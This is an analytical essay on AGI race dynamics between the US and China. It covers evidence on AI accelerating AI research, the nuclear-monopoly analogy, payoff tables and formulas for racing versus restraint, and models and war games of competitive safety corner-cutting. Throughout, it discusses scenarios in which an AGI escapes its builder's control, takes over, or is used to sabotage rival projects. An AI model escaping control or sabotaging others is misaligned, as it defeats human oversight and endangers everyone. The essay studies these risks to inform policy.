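Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe give a different reason to doubt that being first matters much. In *Engines of Power* (2021), they study electricity as an example of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use. They argue that such technologies change military power slowly and mostly indirectly, by raising productivity across the whole economy, and that the gains go to countries with a broad industrial base that can put the technology to use, which may not be the countries that invented it. If AI is like electricity, a country could reach AGI six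 months early and still lose its lead to a rival that adopted it more widely.

Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his work did not lead America to dominate the world, and every developed country has electricity. Cars and computers spread the same way. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having a slightly worse version. The exception is a "fast takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself past some threshold. A six-month lead could then be decisive, but he expects the winner to lose control of the AI, for much the same reason as Katzke and Futerman.

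So Alexander thinks that people who dismiss the danger of losing control of AI because they see it as an ordinary technology have no reason to worry so much about coming second. This is a strong objection to the politicians who call takeover a hoax and also say that whoever wins AI wins everything. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects progress over a year or two that is fast enough to leave a rival's army hopelessly behind, and perhaps slow enough for the developer to keep control.

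Even if AI does improve itself, the country that starts first may not stay ahead. Suppose one country's AI doubles in ability every six months, and a rival's starts six months later but doubles every four. The rival draws level a year after it starts, then pulls ahead. This assumes that each country's AI improves at a steady rate. If AI systems improve faster as they become more capable, the leader's early start also raises its rate of improvement, and the rival needs another advantage to catch up. More computing power is the obvious candidate, and the United States currently has more of it.

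### Is AI research by AI compounding?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power for training. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold gain in the efficiency of AI methods adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. Progress sustains itself if those extra points raise research effort by at least the same factor of 2.7, or about 15% per point.

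To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded, and the engineers probably exaggerated. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues similarly concluded that gains in research productivity were below the threshold but probably approaching it.

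The 15% threshold is uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues assume that the return to research is exactly 1, whereas the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite run from 1.2 to 1.9. If both papers define this return the same way, as they appear to, a return of 1.9 would lower the threshold to about 8% a point, slightly below the 9% estimate.

Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, whose safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling, but in early November it said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That week, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October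 2025. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's analysis of benchmark scores gives 1.9 for Anthropic's models but 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the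 acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Progress compounds only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the last one did. A better tool could instead double a company's speed once, with no further gains. There are some signs of compounding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI's contribution is growing, and that staff using the best internal model claimed to be 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had claimed a few months earlier. Self-reports are a poor measure of productivity, but the upward trend is hard to dismiss.

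Because of the report, some forecasters now think compounding is close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that unless developers deliberately slow down, some company will have AI researchers in 2027 that it would rather keep than its human ones. They warn that their hurried modelling may contain errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below 50%.

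Even a one-time doubling of the pace of progress would widen a lead if the rival could not match it. If a leader six months ahead made two years' worth of progress in a year while its rival made one, the gap would grow to 18 months of progress at the old rate. But the rival could close much of that gap by stealing the method. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself. Anthropic seems to have a similar worry about its competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld evidence partly because publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

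### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. This is probably the closest historical parallel to a temporary monopoly on AGI.

The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. Intelligence analysts had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed the American design to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

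The bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians still argue about how much. After that, the monopoly brought the United States surprisingly little. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. President Truman responded with an airlift. The bomb may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, which would have been a large benefit, but nobody can show that Stalin intended one. For much of the period the United States had few bombs, and its government was unwilling to start a war to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

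Unlike an atomic bomb, an AGI might improve itself and disable a rival's project without killing anyone, which could make it more useful for keeping a lead. A government that would never launch a preventive war might be willing to sabotage a rival this way.

Unlike a stored bomb, however, an AGI might try to escape. The United States kept control of its nuclear weapons throughout a monopoly of about four years, more than ten times the 4.5 months in the example above, and still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. A short AGI monopoly would achieve more only if each month of it gave the builder a far larger advantage than a month of the nuclear monopoly did. Very fast self-improvement could provide that advantage, but the builder would also be most likely to lose control during it.

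## Is it rational to hold back if a rival might not?

A government has to decide whether to race for AGI without knowing what its rival will do. Game theorists describe such choices with a table of payoffs, where a higher number means an outcome the player prefers.

People who oppose a pause usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", a remark quoted in Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven's *The Selfish Moratorium*. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put numbers on this reasoning in order to dispute it. With the United States and China as the players, their table looks like this:

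| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each government would gain by breaking it.

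Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a different game, a trust dilemma. It is also known as a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Their payoffs are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Their printed table gives the column player's payoff first in each pair, the reverse of the usual order. Anyone who reads it the usual way will wrongly conclude that holding back is always the better choice and that there is no dilemma.

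In a trust dilemma, a country should do whatever it expects its rival to do. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Restraint can therefore last without enforcement if each side expects the other to hold back. But a mutual race is just as stable, and two frightened governments could get stuck in one that neither wants.

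The two games differ in whether a country would rather race alone or have both countries hold back. In an ordinary arms race it would rather race alone, because a missile mainly threatens the other side. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is different because the builder risks losing control of it, provoking a war, or giving a few people unchecked power at home. They write that a "non-negligible" probability of these disasters is enough to make both countries prefer mutual restraint. That claim is too strong, because a government that saw a 2% risk and an enormous prize could reasonably prefer to race alone, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

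Companies face this choice as well as governments. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### How much trust is enough?

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability π. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10π to the United States and racing is worth 2π + (1 − π), so holding back is better if π is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they say inspections need not be perfect. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their paper, adds that the worse a race would be, the more uncertainty each side can tolerate.

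However, the answer also depends on how bad it is to hold back while the rival races. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome, yet their table scores it only one point below a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −50 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 86% confident that China was also holding back for restraint to be rational. Inspections would have to be very good to provide that confidence.

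Inspectors must be able to detect cheating without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this is probably impossible for AI in general, because military and civilian systems are so alike. They think superintelligence is an exception, because it would need huge data centres that satellites could spot and because no economy depends on it yet. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier research Katzke and Futerman rely on, are more pessimistic about AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they say that inspectors would have to pry into both military and economic secrets.

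The exception is hard to defend if superintelligence comes from the companies that already sell AI to the public. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the software to find out.

### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

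| | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. AGI could take over, but people could also misuse an AGI they controlled, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid change could break down institutions, and people could gradually hand over power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the first of these dangers.

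Racing would also make alignment harder. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system is too dangerous to develop further, which is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind.

The second revision lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals might steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before it got far enough ahead to dominate them.

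At this point Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense that racing is no longer better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both have a payoff of 3. If the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and holding back has a payoff of 0. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

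Their case therefore depends on the last revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that the two countries could agree on mandatory testing, share safety techniques and check each other's compliance. These benefits are plausible, but most require agreements that the two governments have not yet made. With the final payoffs, holding back is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will do the same.

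Formal models of AI races give some support to the view that holding back can be rational. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest if the harm from losing control would be large enough relative to what it could gain by winning, though they think the scope for a moratorium is currently limited.

### When is building the smaller risk?

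Katzke and Futerman give an example that favours building superintelligence. Suppose the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States regards those two outcomes as equally bad, building carries a 10% chance of disaster and holding back carries a 20% chance, so a government concerned only with its own survival would build.

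We can generalize the example with four quantities:

- p is the chance that a country loses control of its own AGI.
- q is the chance that the rival builds AGI if the country holds back.
- r is the chance that the rival then loses control.
- d is how bad the rival's domination would be, on a scale where 0 is harmless and 1 is as bad as losing control.

Building is the smaller risk only if

p < q[r + (1 − r)d]

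In Katzke and Futerman's example, d is 1 and the right-hand side is simply q, or 20%. If domination is only half as bad as losing control and the rival has a 10% chance of losing control, the threshold falls to 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 11%. If the rival is certain to build, it rises to 55%. The table shows the highest risk p at which building would still make sense, with r fixed at 10%:

| Chance the rival builds (q) | Domination as bad as losing control (d = 1) | Half as bad (d = 0.5) | A tenth as bad (d = 0.1) |
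|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 55% | 19% |

The formula leaves out anything a country would gain by winning. If the benefit of a safe victory were a fifth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, the 11% threshold would rise to about 26%.

So p must be high for the builder-risk argument to hold regardless of what rivals do. Someone who thinks the United States has a 90% chance of losing control should oppose building even in the 55% case, while someone who puts the risk at 10% should oppose it in some cells of the table and support it in others. Tegmark thinks control is very unlikely, so he can say that China's plans don't matter, but people who are more hopeful about control can't assume the same.

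Even a high p may not justify holding back if the rival is just as likely to lose control. If both countries had a 90% chance of losing control, China was certain to build, and d was 0.5, the expected loss would be 0.90 if the United States built first and 0.95 if it held back. Building would be slightly better because China would take the same risk anyway. But if holding back delayed the catastrophe, people would live longer and researchers would have more time to work on control, which could easily outweigh such a small difference.

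### Does speed add to the danger?

The calculation treats p as fixed, but a country that hurries probably raises it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, haste raises the American risk from 10% to 15%, while American restraint lowers the chance that China builds from 20% to 10%. Holding back then becomes the safer choice.

A race could also lead to war before anyone builds superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China can spy on an American project, it can copy the work and keep pace. If it can't, it has more reason to attack. They see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might keep its progress secret, which would be hard because its data centres would be so large. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so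 close that the United States would have no time for safety.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues instead that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do. In a security dilemma, one country's attempts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Her example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles because much of it is private code and data. Kreps concludes that faster development could make the world more stable if governments can watch each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the size of data centres. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

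Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, does not mention Kreps, but his chapter works as a reply. He thinks competition is already leading companies to cut corners. By 2025, outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to one another so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can intervene.

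Brundage has the stronger argument. Kreps's argument depends on governments being fairly open, and she admits that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. Racing makes secrecy more valuable. Her argument is therefore a good reason to publish test results, but a weaker reason to go faster. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. If it is only a few years away, going faster can't shorten that period by as much.

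### Would restraint change what the rival does?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to join in. American officials who announce a race could therefore help create the Chinese project they fear. Whether China would slow down is a separate question that depends on evidence about China.

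A country that holds back can also try to deter its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Countries would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. Such threats could lower q even if neither side trusted the other.

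However, if a project had very good computer security, missiles might be the only way left to stop it, and firing them at another nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a country build powerful AI without large data centres that a rival could attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat might gain some time, but they are unsure whether it would be worth the danger.

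### What if building first does not stop the rival?

So far the calculation has assumed that a country which builds a controllable AGI prevents its rival from building one. That may be wrong, especially if leads last only a few months. Suppose instead that China is certain to build AGI whatever the United States does, and that an American AGI would only protect the United States from Chinese domination. If the risks of the two projects are independent, the United States should build only if

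r + (1 − r)p < r + (1 − r)d

The United States faces China's risk r whether or not it builds, so r cancels out. The United States should therefore build only if its own chance of losing control, p, is smaller than d, the harm of Chinese domination as a fraction of the harm of losing control. If Chinese domination would be half as bad as losing control, building makes sense at any p below 50%. If it would be a tenth as bad, the limit is 10%.

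A second AGI project adds its own risk of escape, and the country that builds it is exposed to that added risk. The Lowy Institute commentary leaves this out. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but race anyway. On its account, ignoring the danger is rational because both countries share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. That would be right if the second project added no danger.

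### Is domination a likelier disaster than extinction?

Many supporters of racing consider permanent authoritarian rule the more likely disaster. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls Chinese dominance of AI the technology's "single greatest risk". These supporters fear that a dictatorship with superintelligence could abolish elections everywhere and watch people so closely that nobody could ever overthrow it.

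Someone can hold this view and still agree that extinction would be far worse. Suppose she puts the chance of losing control at 1% for either country, and the chance that China builds if America holds back at 20%. By the first formula, she should support building even if she thinks Chinese domination would be only about 4% as bad as losing control.

People also disagree about how bad domination would be. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman instead assume that a state considers its own subjugation as bad as human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be substantially worse. People can still hope to outlast a dictatorship, although there is less reason for that hope if AI would make the dictatorship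 permanent.

Domination may also be harder than race supporters expect. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let a country escape nuclear retaliation. A defender could hide its missiles, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. If he is right, a nuclear power that came second would probably lose influence and wealth but keep its independence, so d would be small. Fearon offers no considered view on whether AI itself could escape control.

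Finally, an American victory could also end in dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat any foreign army, the few people who controlled it could also ignore Congress and the courts. A fast, secret project would give the public little chance to prevent this. If a controllable American AGI had a 10% chance of leading to a dictatorship at home, and that would be as bad for Americans as Chinese domination, the 11% threshold from the earlier example would fall to about 6%.

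## What do models and experiments show about racing and safety?

In the last section's payoff tables, each country could only race or hold back. A country or company can also choose how carefully to race, and researchers have built models of how competition affects that choice.

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

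A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures hostility between teams, and it plays roughly the same role as d in the last section. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

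s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). If everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins with s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Both values again stop at 1. These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

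| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

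Surprisingly, disaster is more likely in Armstrong's model when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. This seems to count against the openness that supporters of inspections want, but the result depends on the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to check whether a rival is holding back.

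### What if only one team has to be safe?

We can add a safety standard that binds only one team to Armstrong and colleagues' model, though they do not consider this case. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and e is 0.5. Without a standard, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

Suppose a law makes the leader choose complete safety but does not bind its rival. The rival can then overtake by choosing a safety level just below 0.9, and it will, because a 90% chance of its own success is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get from the leader's success. The overtaking argument is therefore right about who wins. But the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%, because the rival needs to give up only a little safety to win. The leader's expected score rises from 0.2 to 0.45, even though it loses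 the race.

With full hostility, the same law would cut the chance of disaster from 90% to about 10%, but the leader's score would fall from 0.1 to almost nothing. With e at 0.5, the law also makes the leader worse off if its lead is between 0.2 and 0.5, because it could have won fairly safely without the law.

Nobody can measure µ or put a country's lead on this scale, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that some team always builds the AI, which leaves out the choice that matters most to Tegmark, whether to build it at all. It does show that the threat of a shared disaster does not always make competitors careful. In the 50% case, a formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team an expected score of 0.25. Each would have 0.5 if both could commit to complete safety.

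### What if carelessness hurts only the careless?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the model closest to the builder-risk argument. In it, a careless developer moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its own winnings and leaves its competitors unharmed. Players imitate whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

A careless player moves k times as fast as a careful one but runs a risk p of a setback. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything players earn along the way, so we can ignore those earnings. Suppose k is 1.5 and the prize is worth 1 for each round that a careful player needs to reach it. Two careful players share the prize and get 0.5 each per round. Two careless players also share it but finish sooner, so they get 0.75(1 − p) each per round on average. A careless player who faces a careful one takes the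 whole prize, which is worth 1.5(1 − p) per round on average.

| Risk of a setback (p) | Both careful | Careless against careful | Careful against careless | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |

At 20%, two careless players do better than two careful ones. At 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 67% it becomes a trust dilemma.

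Han and colleagues find that the players as a group do better by being careful when p is above 1 − 1/k, which is 33% here. But carefulness spreads by itself only when p is above 1 − 1/(3k), or 78%. Regulation helps when p is between those two values. Above 78% it has no effect, because players are careful anyway, and below 33% it does harm because it delays the prize.

That "harm" includes only losses to the developers. A government that also counted damage to outsiders, such as the organizations hacked in 2026, would want rules at a lower level of risk.

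In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and carelessness dies out even at a 60% risk. Players can then be too careful, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging some risk-taking. Their model also includes players who start out careful and then copy their opponent's last move. Including these players doesn't make a short race safe.

Carelessness spreads in a short race even when it gives the builder a 60% chance of ruin, a result that is awkward for the builder-risk argument.

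However, a careful player in this model gets nothing from a race against a careless one, even if the careless one suffers a setback. In reality, if the setback harmed only the careless country, its rival could carry on and finish. If we give the careful player the prize in that case, the 78% threshold falls to about 54%, which makes restraint easier to sustain, provided the damage stays with the builder.

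A model of imitation is also hard to apply to governments. Developers might learn from many small accidents which habits work, but there may be only one race to AGI, and a country ruined by its own AGI could not copy a more careful country.

Even where regulation would help, regulators may not enforce it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators and users to a model of this kind. In the model, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing in return, so they stop enforcing, however severe the penalties for developers are on paper. Safe development can emerge if governments reward regulators for catching offenders, but only if the AI is not too risky for users. It can also emerge if users refuse to trust AI when its regulator has a bad reputation, but only if enforcement is cheap enough.

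### The safety tax

A developer's "safety tax" is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, compared with building an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how this tax interacts with the price of compute. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

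safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β set how quickly more compute improves safety and performance, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If its safety score is S, its chance of not causing a disaster is S/(1 + S), so a score of 4 gives an 80% chance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and the disaster harms everyone.

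Cheaper compute lets developers buy more of both. If a developer doubles its compute and divides it as before, its safety score changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, that factor is 0.84, so a developer that was 80% safe becomes about 77% safe. If θ is 0.5 instead, the developer becomes about 83% safe. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

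Nobody knows the real value of θ. OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise, which suggests that θ is above zero but doesn't show whether it is above α/β. If θ is above α/β, a tax on compute would make everyone safer, as would anything else that made compute scarcer for all developers.

The results change when one developer has an advantage. A developer far ahead of its rivals can afford to spend heavily on safety. But Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a small advantage can be worse than none, because developers slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead allows time for safety. It also suggests that a government could make matters worse by giving its own companies only a modest advantage over foreign ones.

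The benefit of a large lead depends on the model's assumption that the prize is fixed, so a developer far ahead of its rivals gains little from going faster. That assumption fits governments badly, because a government that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might keep hurrying despite its lead.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they tested their claims by computer on a limited set of values. They found that helping the more safety-conscious developer sometimes backfires because its competitor then takes more risks. Jensen thinks changing the price of compute is not a very promising way to improve safety, and would rather offer discounts to developers that pass a safety audit.

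According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers in the American–Chinese race are already sacrificing as little as they can for safety. The paper cites major AI companies' closures of safety teams as evidence. The closures are consistent with the claim, but a company can move safety work to other teams, and a closure does not show that the race with China was the reason.

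### How do people behave in a small race?

We can't run an experiment on rival governments, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of Han's model on people. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round.

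A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2. But a winner that had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for a winner that had always chosen unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that had done so less often.

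In a race of average length, two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. Yet from the second round on, participants chose unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in the other two.

The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference. This is also a problem for Han's model, because its 78% threshold lies between the two versions. A separate test of how much people liked to gamble did not predict their choices either. In a 10% version that the experimenters added later, people were less careful by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

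The main findings come from analyses that the experimenters had not planned. The clearest is that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 65% or 70%. But a different statistical model, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

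The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, being a step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis and by a fifth in another. The first result was barely statistically significant, and the second was not significant. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that being ahead increased the odds of another unsafe choice.

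The experiment also can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every participant had a competitor. A comparison group developing the same technology alone would have helped. The setbacks were private and cost people a few pounds at most, whereas a government would be risking its citizens' lives. A government would also have advisers and more than two minutes for each decision. Han's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, but the failed predictions were reported openly.

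If governments behave at all like these participants, the result about opponents matters most. It suggests that each side's recklessness encourages the other's, and that a side that visibly holds back might lead its rival to do so too.

### What happens when people play governments?

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a role-playing game that is closer to international politics. The researchers ran 43 sessions of the game, called Intelligence Rising, between 2020 and 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people took part, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and decided how to use their AI researchers, and they could keep their actions secret. A facilitator worked out the results, often with dice.

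No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent danger, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Companies often told governments how important safety was and then neglected it themselves. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build the technology together, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret.

Leads were also hard to keep. Teams constantly stole one another's models and research. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, the danger that worries Katzke and Futerman. Some games ended badly even though one team took safety seriously, because its rival started a war rather than accept permanent domination.

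The best outcomes nearly always involved cooperation, and often a pause before anyone reached AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became convinced that it was critical to have an agreement protecting each country's independence, whoever won. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement, partly because players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States.

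That last observation is weak evidence about Beijing. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were already interested in the risks of AI, so they were acting out their own idea of the Chinese government. The facilitators also designed the game and decided what happened in it, so if pauses turned out well, that may be because the facilitators expected them to. They then wrote the paper partly from memory, since they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

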